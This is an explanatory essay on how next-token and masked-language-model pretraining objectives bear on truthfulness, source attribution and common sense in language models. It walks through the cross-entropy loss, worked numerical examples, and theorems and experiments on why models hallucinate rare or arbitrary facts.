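# How next-token and masked pretraining shape truthfulness, source attribution and common sense in language models

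## What next-token and masked pretraining reward

A language model is a computer system that assigns probabilities to pieces of text. The models behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini all went through a long first stage of training, called pretraining, in which a model learns to predict parts of a huge body of text. The two classic forms of pretraining are next-token prediction, in which the model predicts each piece of text from everything before it, and masked language modelling, in which it predicts hidden pieces from the words on both sides.

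Neither task includes a label for truth or, as a rule, a record of who wrote what. People use the resulting systems to answer questions, find sources and reason about ordinary life. The systems are known to give false answers with confidence, omit or invent sources, and make mistakes about everyday matters that most adults get right. To judge how far pretraining causes these failures, we first need to know what quantity it minimises.

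### Next-token prediction

Language models process text as tokens, each of which is a word or part of a word. Common English words are mostly single tokens, while words in other languages are split more often. Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in the standard textbook *Speech and Language Processing*, count 27 tokens in a 12-word German title. A model has a fixed vocabulary, usually of tens or hundreds of thousands of tokens. Given the text so far, its neural network computes a score for every token in the vocabulary, and a function called softmax turns the scores into probabilities that add up to one. In the textbook's example, the next token after "so long and thanks for" has a 44% probability of being "all" and a 33% probability of being "the".

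A model that can do this for one token can also give a probability to a whole text. By the chain rule of probability,

$$P(w_1,\dots,w_n)=\prod_{i=1}^{n}P(w_i\mid w_1,\dots,w_{i-1}).$$

The rule is exact, so predicting one token at a time loses nothing. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) uses this to reject the idea that false answers come from "autocomplete" itself. The paper points out that people also produce one word at a time and that, statistically, this matters no more for a model than for a person.

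Training adjusts the network's parameters, the numbers inside it, to make one quantity small. This is the cross-entropy loss, the average of minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that actually occurred:

$$L=-\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\ln P(w_t\mid w_1,\dots,w_{t-1}).$$

The loss is measured in nats when it is calculated with natural logarithms. It is zero for a token to which the model gave a probability of 100%, 0.69 nats at 50% and 4.61 nats at 1%, and it grows without limit as the probability approaches zero. After each batch of text, an algorithm called gradient descent shifts the parameters slightly in the direction that lowers the loss.

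Nobody has to label the text beforehand, because the next token serves as the answer. Jurafsky and Martin compare the procedure to a guessing game that the mathematician Claude Shannon described in 1951, in which a player guesses a hidden passage piece by piece and is told the right answer after every miss. Textbooks call the answer the "correct" next token, but this means only that it comes next in the document, even if the document is mistaken.

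Jurafsky and Martin explain that during training, the model always receives the real preceding text, even where it would have predicted something different. In use, each token the model produces becomes part of the context for the next one. Pretraining therefore never scores what a model would write after making a mistake.

### A worked example: the capital of Australia

Take an invented corpus in which the words "The capital of Australia is" occur many times. Canberra, the right answer, follows 70% of the time and Sydney follows 30% of the time. Assume for now that nothing else in the surrounding text helps to tell the two cases apart. A model that gives probability *q* to Canberra and the rest to Sydney has an average loss at this position of

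$$L(q)=-0.7\ln q-0.3\ln(1-q).$$

The minimum lies at *q* = 0.7, exactly the proportion in the corpus.

| Probability on Canberra | Probability on Sydney | Loss in nats | Wrong answers in 100 random draws | Likeliest word |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 30% | 0.61 | 30 | Canberra |
| 90% | 10% | 0.76 | 10 | Canberra |
| 99% | 1% | 1.39 | 1 | Canberra |

The model that reproduces the mixture has an average loss of 0.61 nats. The model that puts almost all its probability on the true answer, Canberra, has an average loss of 1.39 nats, more than twice as much. Its loss is about a third of a nat lower on each Canberra sentence, but on each Sydney sentence it is 4.61 nats, compared with 1.20 for the first model. A model that put all its probability on Canberra would have an infinite loss.

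Cross-entropy is the sum of the corpus's entropy and the Kullback–Leibler divergence. The entropy, here 0.61 nats, is the lowest cross-entropy any model can reach. The divergence measures how far the model's probabilities are from those of the corpus. It is 0.78 nats for the surer model, and it is zero only when the two sets of probabilities match.

The answer a user sees also depends on how the system picks a word from the probabilities. Random sampling picks each word in proportion to its probability, so the best-scoring model answers "Sydney" three times in ten. Greedy decoding always picks the most likely word, so the model answers "Canberra" every time, which hides the error without changing the probabilities. This works only because most of the sentences in the corpus are correct. If 60% of them had ended in "Sydney", greedy decoding would have raised the error rate from 60% to 100%.

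Most practical systems fall between these extremes because, as Jurafsky and Martin note, greedy text tends to be generic and repetitive. They usually divide the scores by a number called the temperature before the softmax, and a temperature below one sharpens the distribution. At a temperature of 0.5, the 70/30 mixture becomes roughly 84/16, and at 0.1 Canberra gets more than 99.9%. Lowering the temperature favours whatever was already most probable, whether or not it is true.

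The assumption that the surrounding text doesn't help predict the answer is artificial. If Sydney appeared mainly in careless forum posts and Canberra mainly in atlases, a model would get the lowest loss by predicting Sydney after text that resembles those posts and Canberra after text that resembles an atlas. Training therefore rewards a model for distinguishing kinds of writing, including reliable from unreliable, and for imitating whichever kind the context resembles. A user's question may resemble either reliable or unreliable writing.

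### Masked language modelling

*BERT* (Devlin, Chang and colleagues, 2018) introduced Google's model of that name. The researchers wanted each word's internal representation to draw on the text to its right as well as its left. Ordinary next-token prediction rules this out, because a network that can look ahead can read the word it is supposed to predict. They instead corrupted some of the words in the text and trained the network to recover the originals.

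The procedure picks 15% of the tokens at random. It replaces 80% of these with a special blank symbol and 10% with a random token, and leaves the remaining 10% unchanged. If it picks the last word of "my dog is hairy", the network usually receives "my dog is" and a blank, sometimes "my dog is apple", and sometimes the original sentence. In all three cases, the network has to give a probability to "hairy".

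Pretraining does not use the blank every time because the blank never occurs in the later tasks for which people adapt the model, and a network that had learned to work only at blanks would be poorly prepared for them. Under the three-way scheme, the network cannot identify which words it will have to predict or which are random replacements, so it must keep a usable representation of every token. The random replacements affect only 1.5% of all tokens, which is too few to do visible harm, according to Devlin and colleagues.

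The loss has the same form as before. If *M* is the set of picked positions and *x̃* the damaged text, then

$$L_{\text{masked}}=-\frac{1}{|M|}\sum_{i\in M}\ln P(x_i\mid \tilde{x}).$$

The other 85% of tokens serve as context and add nothing to the loss, so the model learns more slowly per pass through the data. BERT was trained for about 40 passes over 3.3 billion words of books and Wikipedia. It was also trained to predict whether two passages were adjacent in the original text, a task some of its successors dropped.

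Masked pretraining alone does not produce a left-to-right text generator. BERT predicts a missing token from a nearly complete text, using the words on both sides, but a sentence still being written has no words to the right yet. One can put a row of blanks after an opening phrase, but training hid only scattered tokens, so a long run of blanks is unfamiliar and the quality falls. The training formula also scores each hidden token separately. With two neighbouring blanks in a sentence about a flight, the network might favour "Los" for one and "York" for the other, each plausible alone. These estimates also can't be multiplied to give the probability of a whole text, as next-token probabilities can under the chain rule. Jurafsky and Martin describe BERT-type models as tools for interpreting text, such as sorting reviews into favourable and unfavourable. The large assistants descend from the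 next-token line, though newer masked diffusion models do generate text by filling in blanks over many steps.

Switching from next-token to masked prediction makes fairly little difference to truthfulness. If the last word of the Australia sentence is masked, the best-scoring prediction is again 70% Canberra and 30% Sydney, unless the words that follow help show which city the text names, as a clause about the federal parliament would.

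### What the loss leaves out

Neither formula has a term for truth, so a false sentence in the corpus counts as much as a true one. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025), a plain-language companion to the paper by Kalai and colleagues, stresses that the model gets only positive examples of fluent language, with no statement marked as false. Developers filter their data, and a filter that favours encyclopedias over spam probably raises the share of true sentences. But such a filter works on whole documents and doesn't change the loss.

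A model's predictions can depend on a web page's address, owner or date only if the training text includes them. When a source does appear in the text, in a phrase such as "according to the census" or in a list of references, the model is trained to predict it like any other tokens. Giving the real author and title a high probability lowers the loss. But the loss is averaged over tokens, so a reference with the right journal and year and an invented title would still get credit for the many tokens that match the real one. Full source attribution means naming a document that states and supports a claim, and the loss doesn't measure whether a cited document does this.

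The loss also doesn't depend on how serious an error is. If a model gives 1% probability to the correct digit in a drug dose and 1% to the correct adjective in a film review, each adds 4.61 nats, even though an error in the dose could do more harm.

Finally, the loss covers only what people wrote. Few writers mention that a cup of tea left on a table stays there, or that a person is usually shorter than a door. The model can learn such common sense, the everyday knowledge that speakers usually leave unstated, only from sentences whose writers assume it. People tend to write about the unusual and omit the obvious. This tendency, called reporting bias, makes simple word counts a poor guide to common sense.

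### Why prediction still requires knowledge

The loss usually rewards factual knowledge, because the easiest way to predict accurate text is usually to have the information in it. Jurafsky and Martin illustrate this with unfinished sentences. To complete "The square root of 4 is", a model needs some arithmetic, and to complete "The author of 'A Room of One's Own' is", it needs the name Virginia Woolf. To predict "flowers" after a list of roses, dahlias and peonies, it needs to have grouped them. Another of their examples, "The professor said that he", shows that a model learns stereotypes this way as readily as facts.

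The pressure to learn a fact depends on how often it appears in the corpus. In *PretrainRL*, Liu, Lv and colleagues (2026) write that the next-token objective compels a model to absorb facts but also leaves it open to the imbalances of the corpus. They imagine a corpus that mentions the red shoes of brand A a thousand times as often as the blue shoes of brand B. A model may then learn to link "shoes are" with "red" and ignore the brand. A model that fully minimised the loss would use the brand, since it is in the context. An imperfect one might not, because ignoring the brand adds 6.9 nats to the loss on each blue sentence but only about 0.008 nats on average over all the shoe sentences. Some failures of truthfulness therefore occur because the model has not reached the minimum of the loss, whereas the Sydney answers in the earlier example occur at the minimum.

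A model can also answer a question wrongly even though the right answer is among its more probable continuations. Liu and colleagues tested Qwen3-8B, an open Alibaba model that had only been pretrained, on a collection of factual questions called PopQA. Its accuracy was 16%, but for 37% of the questions a right answer was among the model's several most probable continuations.

What a model learns depends on patterns in the text as well as on how often something appears. Spelling and closing brackets follow rules that recur throughout the text, and OpenAI observes that large pretrained models rarely get them wrong. Birthdays follow no rule, so a model that has not stored a person's birthday cannot work it out from other people's. Kalai and colleagues prove that pretraining leads to false answers to such questions even when the training text contains no errors.

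### From base model to assistant

A base model is a model that has been pretrained but not trained further. It continues text, and a continuation is sometimes a poor reply. Jurafsky and Martin cite an early OpenAI GPT model that was asked to explain the moon landing to a six-year-old and produced a similar request about the theory of gravity. This was a reasonable prediction, because lists of requests are common on the web.

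Post-training turns the base model into an assistant. It includes training on instructions with good responses, on pairs of responses in which people or other models preferred one, and on tasks such as mathematics where a program can check the answer. These stages add judgements that pretraining lacked, but not always about truth. Jurafsky and Martin reproduce an item from a well-known preference dataset in which the preferred answer falsely states that all processed foods in bottles are called smoothies. Still, Kalai and Vempala argued in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023) that models which predict well may need post-training to limit false statements about arbitrary facts that tend to appear only once in the training data.

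Such errors are usually called hallucinations, meaning plausible falsehoods that a model states confidently. A misspelling is an error but not a hallucination. Kalai and colleagues asked the open model DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday three times, telling it to answer only if it knew the date. It gave three different dates, all wrong.

A model is calibrated if its stated probabilities match observed frequencies, so that about 70% of the answers it gives with 70% confidence are right. In the Australia example, the 70/30 model matches the corpus perfectly but is underconfident about geography, because Canberra is right every time. Kalai and colleagues use "calibration" to mean a match with the training distribution, which in their proof contains no errors, and they argue that minimising cross-entropy tends to produce it. This kind of calibration does not require knowledge, since a model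 that gave every possible text the same probability would pass their test without knowing any language.

Abstention means declining to answer, for example by saying "I don't know". A system that always abstained would never state a falsehood, but it would predict text very badly. If a model put 99% on "I don't know" after "The capital of Australia is" and divided the last 1% between the cities in the corpus's proportions, its loss would be 5.22 nats, against 0.61 for a model that divided all of its probability that way. Pretraining favours an admission of ignorance only where writers tend to make one, and they seldom do so after starting a sentence about a capital.

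Evaluations also need to count abstentions separately from accuracy. In 2025, OpenAI reported similar accuracy for two of its models on SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions, with o4-mini right 24% of the time and gpt-5-thinking-mini 22%. But o4-mini abstained on 1% of the questions and was wrong on 75%, while gpt-5-thinking-mini abstained on 52% and was wrong on 26%. Both models had been through post-training, so the figures cannot show how much of the difference began in pretraining.

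Kinds of evidence differ in what they can establish about cause. A proof shows what follows from its assumptions, but not whether a real system meets them. Training experiments come closest to isolating a cause because researchers change the data or the prediction task and hold the rest fixed, but cost often limits them to models much smaller than those in use. Tracing and corpus studies link an output to particular documents or word counts, but it can be hard to tell whether the link is causal without retraining the model. Tests of finished models measure how large a weakness is, but they can separate the effects of different training stages only if testers also have the base model. Observing systems in use shows what people encounter, but it mixes the effects of pretraining with those of post-training, search tools and hidden instructions.

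## What the mathematics implies about false answers

False sentences in the training text can cause false answers, but removing them all would not eliminate false answers. Kalai and Vempala proved that a model that predicts text well must still invent facts of a certain kind. *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, *Nature*, 2026) extended the proof to models that respond to questions and may answer "I don't know".

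Any such proof has to allow for models that never make errors. Kalai and colleagues describe three in the 2025 preprint of the *Nature* paper. One always answers "I don't know", one recites a random document from an error-free corpus, and one matches the source of the training text perfectly. The first two predict new text poorly, and the third would need more data than is practical. The theorem therefore has to be restricted to models that predict well but learned from a limited sample.

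### Using a model's probabilities to judge a text

The central idea is that producing valid text is at least as hard as recognising it. A finite set of plausible texts is divided into a set *V* of valid texts and a set *E* of errors, of sizes |*V*| and |*E*|. The training text comes from a source in which each text *x* has probability *p*(*x*) and every error has probability zero. The model assigns each text a probability *p̂*(*x*). Its error rate, err, is the total probability it assigns to *E*, which is the chance that a text sampled from it is an error.

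Now imagine a test in which half of the items come from the source, and are therefore valid, and the other half are errors picked uniformly at random. The model can take this test without further training. If it gives a text a probability above 1/|*E*|, the text counts as "valid", and otherwise as "error". The misclassification rate, err<sub>iiv</sub>, is the share of items this rule gets wrong (the subscript stands for "Is-It-Valid"). Nobody has to run the test, because it serves only as a step in the proof. Kalai and colleagues show that for every model,

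$$\text{err}\;\ge\;2\,\text{err}_{\text{iiv}}-\frac{|V|}{|E|}-\delta .$$

The second term on the right is small whenever false answers far outnumber valid ones. The third compares the model with the source on the set *T* of texts that the model rates above the cut:

$$\delta=|\hat p(T)-p(T)|,\qquad T=\{x:\hat p(x)>1/|E|\}.$$

Suppose, for example, that the source always gives one person's birthday correctly. Ignoring leap years, there are 364 wrong dates and two valid answers, the right date and "I don't know", so |*V*|/|*E*| is about 0.5% and the cut is 1/364, or 0.27%.

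| Model | Misclassification rate | δ | Lower bound on error | Actual error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal probability on all 365 dates | 50% | 0% | 99.5% | 99.7% |
| 90% on the right date, the rest spread evenly | 0% | 10% | none | 10% |
| Always "I don't know" | 50% | 100% | none | 0% |
| Always the same wrong date | 50.1% | 100% | none | 100% |

The first model has no information about the person and matches the source as well as such a model can, and for it the bound is almost exact. The factor of two is needed because a classifier with no information gets half of the test wrong, while a generator with no information is wrong nearly every time. For the other three models the right-hand side is negative, so the theorem doesn't constrain their error rates. The last row shows that a large δ removes the guarantee of error without making a model truthful.

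### The steps of the proof

The proof treats the texts above and below the cut separately. Above it, the classifier's mistakes are the errors that the model produces with a probability greater than 1/|*E*|. The |*E*| errors share half of the test equally, so each has a weight of 1/(2|*E*|). The model's probability for each error above the cut is therefore more than twice that error's weight in the test, so the model's error rate there is at least twice the classifier's misclassification rate.

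Below the cut, the mistakes are valid texts that the model rated too low. If 30% of the source's probability falls there, these texts make up 15% of the test, and the classifier gets all of them wrong. By the definition of δ, the model also puts at least 30% − δ of its own probability below the cut. Very little of this, at most |*V*|/|*E*|, can be on valid texts, because there are only |*V*| of them and none has more than 1/|*E*|. The rest, at least 30% − δ − |*V*|/|*E*|, must be on errors. Adding the results for texts above and below the cut gives the theorem.

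The same argument applies to questions. Each question *c* has its own set of valid answers, *V<sub>c</sub>*, and its own set of wrong answers, *E<sub>c</sub>*. The ratio |*V*|/|*E*| becomes the largest number of valid answers to any question divided by the smallest number of wrong answers to any question.

### Why pretraining keeps δ small

The theorem would matter little if δ were usually large. Kalai and colleagues argue that minimising cross-entropy keeps it small, and the reason takes only a few lines. Take a trained model, multiply the probabilities of all texts above the cut by a number *s*, and rescale so that everything again adds up to one. The average loss per text becomes

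$$L(s)=L(1)-p(T)\ln s+\ln\bigl(s\,\hat p(T)+1-\hat p(T)\bigr).$$

At *s* = 1 the slope of this function is *p̂*(*T*) − *p*(*T*), whose absolute value is δ. If δ is not zero, a small change of *s* in the right direction lowers the loss, so the model was not at a minimum. For example, if a model puts 60% of its probability above the cut and the source puts only 50% there, setting *s* to two thirds closes the gap and lowers the loss by 0.02 nats per text.

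This works only if the network can make such an adjustment, at least approximately. The argument also concerns the loss over the whole source, whereas training lowers the loss on a finite sample. The model that recites its training documents has an excellent loss on the sample, but it gives no probability to true texts outside it, and its δ equals the share of the source that the sample missed. The argument is therefore most convincing for models that predict new text about as well as their training text, which is what developers try to achieve.

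A small δ is a modest requirement because it concerns only a single cut and, as the previous section noted, a model can meet it without knowing any language. An auditor could estimate δ by comparing how often training texts and the model's texts fall above the cut. This would require a figure for |*E*|, which is easy to find for birthdays but not for open-ended prose.

### Facts that appear once

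The theorem links false answers to misclassification, whose causes are better understood. One cause is the lack of a pattern to learn, which Kalai and colleagues model with "arbitrary facts". Each question has one right answer, drawn at random from a list of possible answers, independently of all other questions. When a question appears in the source text, it is followed by either the right answer or an abstention, and both count as valid.

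The result depends on the singleton rate, sr, which is the number of questions answered exactly once in the training data divided by the number *N* of training examples. For example, if ten statements about birthdays include eight about Einstein and one each about two strangers, the singleton rate is 20%, even though two of the three people appear only once. The error rate likewise weights each question by how often it comes up, so a 20% error rate does not mean that a model is wrong about one person in five.

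The singleton rate matters because it estimates the missing mass, which is the probability that the next observation will be of a kind not yet seen. Alan Turing devised this estimate, and the statistician I. J. Good published it in 1953. If a naturalist has caught 1,000 butterflies, and 50 of them belong to species caught only once, the estimated chance that the next butterfly belongs to a new species is 50/1,000, or 5%. The estimate works because a species that makes up a fraction *q* of the population has a probability *q*(1 − *q*)<sup>*N*</sup> of being absent from *N* catches and then turning up in the next one. Its expected contribution to the share of catches that belong to species caught only once is *q*(1 − *q*)<sup>*N*−1</sup>, which is nearly the same. Summed over all species, the two quantities differ by at most 1/*N*.

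For language models, the missing mass is the chance that the source answers a question which the training data never answered. The supplement to *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* uses a simple trick to show that a model must do badly on such questions. Since training revealed nothing about the answers, we may pretend that chance picks them only after training has finished. The model has by then fixed which answers it rates above the cut, and whatever it chose, its expected misclassification rate on those questions is one half. Doubling this gives roughly the missing mass, and the missing mass is roughly the singleton rate. With a probability of at least 99%, then,

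$$\text{err}\;\ge\;\text{sr}-\frac{2}{\min_c|E_c|}-\frac{35+6\ln N}{\sqrt N}-\delta .$$

The 2 in the second term counts the two valid responses, the right answer and an abstention. The third term allows for an unlucky sample. Suppose the singleton rate for birthdays is 20% and δ is zero. With 100 million training examples, the bound is 20% − 0.5% − 1.5%, or about 18%. With 10,000, the third term alone is 90%, so the formula gives no information.

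| Training examples | Allowance for chance | Lower bound on error | Error that a calibrated method can stay within |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 90.3% | none | 32.9% |
| 1 million | 11.8% | 7.7% | 21.2% |
| 100 million | 1.5% | 18.0% | 20.1% |
| 1 billion | 0.5% | 18.9% | 20.0% |

The bound is informative only above roughly 330,000 examples. Each example is a question with an answer, and these are much scarcer than tokens. The main text of the *Nature* paper simplifies the result to a hallucination rate of at least 20% when 20% of birthday facts appear once, which is a fair approximation only for large samples.

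The last column comes from the second half of the theorem, which shows that nobody could prove a much higher minimum. The supplement describes a method that memorises every answer in the training data and, on all other questions, abstains as often as the source does and otherwise picks an answer at random. This method is perfectly calibrated, and its error rate is at most slightly above the singleton rate.

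The same method shows why adding "I don't know" to the training text does not fully prevent false answers. A calibrated model learns how often "I don't know" follows a question in the text, but it has to give an answer the rest of the time, whether or not it has learned the correct one. Adding more abstentions helps only to the extent that they replace answers that would have appeared only once in the text.

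Kalai and Vempala proved a similar bound for models that generate text without a question. Their example is a post reporting that Alexa Wilkins had a tuna sandwich for lunch last Tuesday. If half of all such posts report something found nowhere else, a calibrated model that writes such posts should invent about half of them. Their proof assumes that all unseen statements are equally likely to be true. They point out that this assumption would fail if people had predictable eating habits, since a model could learn the habits and make fewer errors.

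Real facts often have such partial patterns and overlap with one another. For example, someone who ate at a restaurant on Tuesday has also eaten there at some time. Kalai and Vempala concede that the messiness of the world might push the minimum below their bound. The *Nature* version adds the assumption that the training data consist of model dialogues with the same mix of questions that users will ask. Kalai and colleagues call this assumption unrealistic and expect more errors when it fails. Neither paper measures the singleton rate of a real training corpus, so the theorem explains why rare facts lead to errors but does not predict the error rate of any particular product. Kalai and colleagues report that later work largely confirms the relation in simulations, where researchers control the facts.

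### Which models the theorem covers

The proof uses only the probability that a model gives to a whole response, which supports the earlier point that next-token prediction itself is not the cause. The same limit applies to any method that fits a probability distribution to text. Kalai and Vempala accept that a left-to-right generator may write an opening that it cannot truthfully complete, but they attribute this to limits on computation. The theorem does not cover BERT-type models, because masked training does not yield the probability of a whole text. This does not help those models with arbitrary facts, since a model cannot learn a birthday that is missing from the training text, whatever order it reads the text in.

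The restriction to calibrated models is more important. Kalai and colleagues reject the common reading of the theorem as proof that hallucination is inevitable. They describe a system that looks up answers in a database (such as the chemical symbol for gold), does arithmetic with a calculator (such as 3 + 8), and answers "I don't know" to everything else, so it never hallucinates. This is consistent with the theorem because the system abstains far more often than its source text does, which makes δ large.

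It follows that a truthful assistant has to be badly calibrated in this special sense. A model that declines to guess unknown birthdays departs from the patterns in its training text, but it can still be well calibrated in the ordinary sense. Pretraining gives a model no incentive to depart from those patterns, but post-training can. In a 2025 talk on the work of Kalai and colleagues, Vempala said that post-training could in principle eliminate hallucination. The group blames the persistence of hallucination largely on tests that reward guessing.

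### Invented references and poor models

Made-up books and articles are among the best-known hallucinations, but the singleton theorem does not explain them well. Authors want their work noticed, so a typical paper appears on a web page, in a CV, in indexes and in other papers' reference lists. Kalai and Vempala add that even papers nobody cites tend to appear in several of these places. The singleton rate for references should therefore be low, and where it is close to zero, the theorem sets no minimum hallucination rate.

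Kalai and colleagues suspect that a poor model is the cause instead. A database of titles compiled from the training data would be more reliable than the network trained on it, so the data contained the information and the network failed to keep it in usable form. Kalai and Vempala suggest limited capacity as one reason, since the parameters have to store much besides titles. Both papers reach their explanations by ruling out alternatives. Neither counts how often real references occur in a corpus or shows that the invented ones concern well-documented works. If the explanation is right, however, better networks or changes to pretraining could reduce invented references without post-training, which is not true of errors about facts that appear once in the training data.

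The classification theorem does cover poor models in general. If no setting of a network's parameters can separate valid answers from wrong ones, the misclassification rate stays high however much data there is. Kalai and colleagues illustrate this with trigram models, which dominated in the 1980s and 1990s and predicted each word from the previous two. After "She lost it and was completely out of" or the same sentence with "He", a trigram model predicts the next word from "out of" alone, so it cannot make "her mind" more likely in the first case and "his mind" more likely in the second. If the two sentences are equally common and these are the only possible endings, its error rate is at least one half.

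Counting letters is a more recent example. In ten trials in 2025, Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 how many Ds are in "DEEPSEEK", and it answered 2 or 3 each time. The model receives the word as four tokens, not as letters. DeepSeek-R1, a related model trained to reason step by step, spells the word out first and reliably gets the count right. In their preprint, Kalai and colleagues assume that the two models had similar training data and conclude that the fault lay in DeepSeek-V3 itself. They also attribute false answers to problems that are too hard to compute, questions unlike anything in the training text, and errors in that text.

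### Giving up calibration is not enough

Although the theorem applies only to calibrated models, Das and Srivastava (2026) show in *Innovation* that miscalibration alone does not prevent hallucination. They use the framework of Kalai and Vempala and define innovation as giving any probability to statements outside the training data. A model that hallucinates must innovate, because all the training statements are true. They prove that, with high probability, a model that innovates also hallucinates.

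The proof assumes that at most *K* statements are true, a tiny fraction of the set *U* of unseen statements, and that all unseen statements are equally likely to be true. Each unseen statement then has at most a *K*/|*U*| chance of being true. If a model gives probability to even one of them, that statement is false with a probability of at least 1 − *K*/|*U*|. Similar reasoning gives a lower bound on the rate of hallucination. With a million true statements and a trillion unseen ones, there is a 99% chance that at least 99.99% of the probability the model gives to unseen statements goes to false ones.

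Das and Srivastava describe a model that must either scatter its probability over many unseen statements, nearly all of them false, or spike on a few, with no way to pick the true ones. More training data does not change this as long as the model keeps producing unseen statements. Under the same two assumptions, Kalai and Vempala's original bound weakened as the corpus grew, which left open the possibility that more data alone could solve the problem.

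The result depends mainly on the assumption of equal likelihood, which rules out learning by rule. Rules let a model write a correct sum or a grammatical sentence that nobody has written before. Innovation is therefore dangerous only where rules don't settle the truth, so the result is best read as applying to arbitrary facts. A model can also still abstain, since falling back on "I don't know" is not innovating if the phrase occurs in the training data. Das and Srivastava add that feedback on the truth of a model's outputs might reduce hallucination even if the model goes on innovating.

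They also tested the relation on a small scale, using simple models that predict each word from the previous one to six words. The models learned from 2,350 short customer reviews and then wrote their own. A human and four language models judged whether each text could pass as a review, and the share that failed closely followed the share that was new. Sounding like a review is a weak stand-in for being true, and the models were primitive, so the experiment provides little evidence about current assistants.

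### Arguments that hallucination is inevitable

*Hallucination is Inevitable* (Xu, Jain and Kankanhalli, 2024) argues, without using probability, that no computer program can avoid hallucination. The paper defines a formal world in which every question has exactly one correct answer and some program can compute it. A model hallucinates if, at every stage of its training, it gets at least one question wrong.

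The proof uses diagonalisation, a method Georg Cantor introduced to show that some infinite sets are larger than others. It numbers the models 1, 2, 3 and so on, counting each stage of training as a separate model, and numbers the questions in the same way. It then constructs a world in which the right answer to question 1 differs from model 1's answer, the right answer to question 2 differs from model 2's, and so on, so every model is wrong at least once. To make every model wrong infinitely often, the proof makes the right answer to each question differ from the answers of every model with the same or a lower number. Model 5 then fails on question 5 and on every later one.

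The argument applies to any list of models that a program can produce, including the list of all models whose running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the input length. Xu and colleagues believe that this list includes every existing language model. More data, a larger network or a better prompt cannot help, because the improved versions are already on the list.

The proof's weak point is that it fixes a list of models first and then constructs a truth that contradicts them. A program that answers perfectly does exist in that world, since the truth is computable by definition, but it is not on the list. The theorem therefore rules out a single list of models, or a single training procedure, that succeeds in every possible world. Xu and colleagues go further and conclude that hallucination is unavoidable in the real world because the formal world is part of it, but this does not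 tell us which real questions a model will get wrong.

The examples that Xu and colleagues give are all heavy computations. One is listing every string of length *n* made from two characters, where the number of steps doubles each time *n* increases by one. Birthdays, by contrast, can be stored in a simple lookup table. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that their result does not explain errors on problems that a model can compute. Most of the false answers that concern users are errors of this kind. Xu and colleagues also exempt models that receive outside knowledge, such as from a search engine or a database.

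Suzuki, He and colleagues (2025), in *Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible*, accept the theorem and strengthen it by proving that there is a single set of right answers on which every possible program errs infinitely often, though no program could compute those answers. But they deny that this explains any practical failure, because an infinite set of questions can have a very small total probability. There are infinitely many questions longer than a million characters, and people hardly ever ask one. Suzuki and colleagues prove that with enough good training data, and some knowledge of how long questions tend to be, a suitable method can make the probability of hallucination as small as one likes.

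This is consistent with the singleton theorem, because the missing mass also shrinks towards zero as the training data grow, provided the source never changes. The disagreement that matters in practice is about how fast this happens. Kalai and Vempala point out that when a few items are very common and most are rare, a constant fraction of the items often appears exactly once, even as the collection grows. The amount of training data needed may therefore exceed everything people have written.

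The other reply to this argument is that a model can abstain. The definition used by Xu and colleagues counts "I don't know" as a hallucination, because it is not the one correct answer. In their discussion, however, they grant that a model that never answers never hallucinates, and that a model may refuse any number of questions before it answers one. Their argument applies only once the model answers a question it did not see in training, and even then it shows only that the answer would be false in some possible world.

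A system that abstains to avoid hallucination answers fewer questions, and *Hallucination, abstention, and computable inseparability* (2026) examines how wide a range it can still guarantee to answer. The paper presents no new theorem but restates this as the known problem of separating two sets by computation. In a standard example, one set contains the programs that stop and print 0, and the other contains those that stop and print 1. No procedure that always finishes can sort every member of these two sets correctly. A system that always responds and never errs about these programs must therefore abstain on some that do print 0 or 1.

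## Training experiments with true and false text

The proofs about false answers depend on quantities that nobody has measured in a real corpus. One is the singleton rate, which is the share of training statements about facts that appear only once. Researchers who write the training text themselves can set these quantities, and they know which statements are true, how often each one appears and how much its wording varies.

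Invented facts suit these experiments better than real ones. According to *The Future of Facts* (2026), estimating how often a particular fact occurs in a modern training corpus would not be easy, even with full access to the corpus. The project therefore trains models on made-up facts, such as the cure for a disease called Blue Striped Axzazari. *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs* (2025) adds that a pretrained model may already have been trained on most real facts, so an experimenter cannot tell which ones are new to it.

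This control makes the experiments less realistic. Most of the networks are far smaller than commercial models, and they learn from equations or filled-in templates. The experiments can show that one feature of a text is enough to cause an effect under the ordinary loss, but not how strong the effect is in a large assistant, whose training text mixes many such features. Results that recur across model sizes and network designs are a better guide to large models than results from a single small model.

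### Facts that appear once

Kalai and Vempala's theorem relates false output to the singleton rate. Miao and Kearns (2025), in *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, varied this rate by changing how much the training statements repeated. Each statement came from a film database and listed an actor, a co-star, a film, a director, a genre and a year. They trained bigram models, which predict each item from the previous one alone, on 10,000 statements, and each model then generated another 10,000. As the singleton rate rose from 0% to 100%, the share of generated statements that were false rose roughly linearly from about 0% to about 50%.

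A bigram model generates false statements by splicing together parts of true ones. After generating "drama", it may add the year of any drama in the training set, regardless of which film it just named. When a true statement appears many times, the links between its items are strong, so the model tends to reproduce the whole statement. Link strength does little to distinguish true statements from spliced ones if every statement appears only once.

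The experiment supports the direction of the theorem more than its exact numbers. The original bound is the singleton rate minus miscalibration, apart from small corrections, so false output of 50% at a singleton rate of 100% implies miscalibration of at least about one half. Miao and Kearns did find that miscalibration rose with the singleton rate. They also report that the size of the effect varied with the type of model and the data, so they tested only the qualitative relation.

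The bound suggests that a model could hallucinate less if it were worse calibrated. To test this, Miao and Kearns strengthened the links in trained bigram models for a random subset of the training statements, as if each statement had occurred once more. Strengthening 312 statements, about 6% of the training set, halved false output in some cases, mainly where the singleton rate was high. The models then wrote those statements more often than their true frequency warranted, which left less probability for doubtful combinations. Strengthening all the statements equally had no effect, because the proportions stayed the same.

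Neural networks gave weaker and less consistent results. Miao and Kearns fine-tuned four older pretrained models on 10,000 invented biographies. With T5-small, a Google model that reads its input in both directions, repeating 5% of the examples ten times late in training cut false output by about 40%. With two sizes of GPT-2, OpenAI's next-token model from 2019, repetition at the start of training cut false output by only 8–10%, and repetition at the end increased it. The GPT-2 result is probably more relevant to today's assistants, but it comes from fine-tuning, not pretraining.

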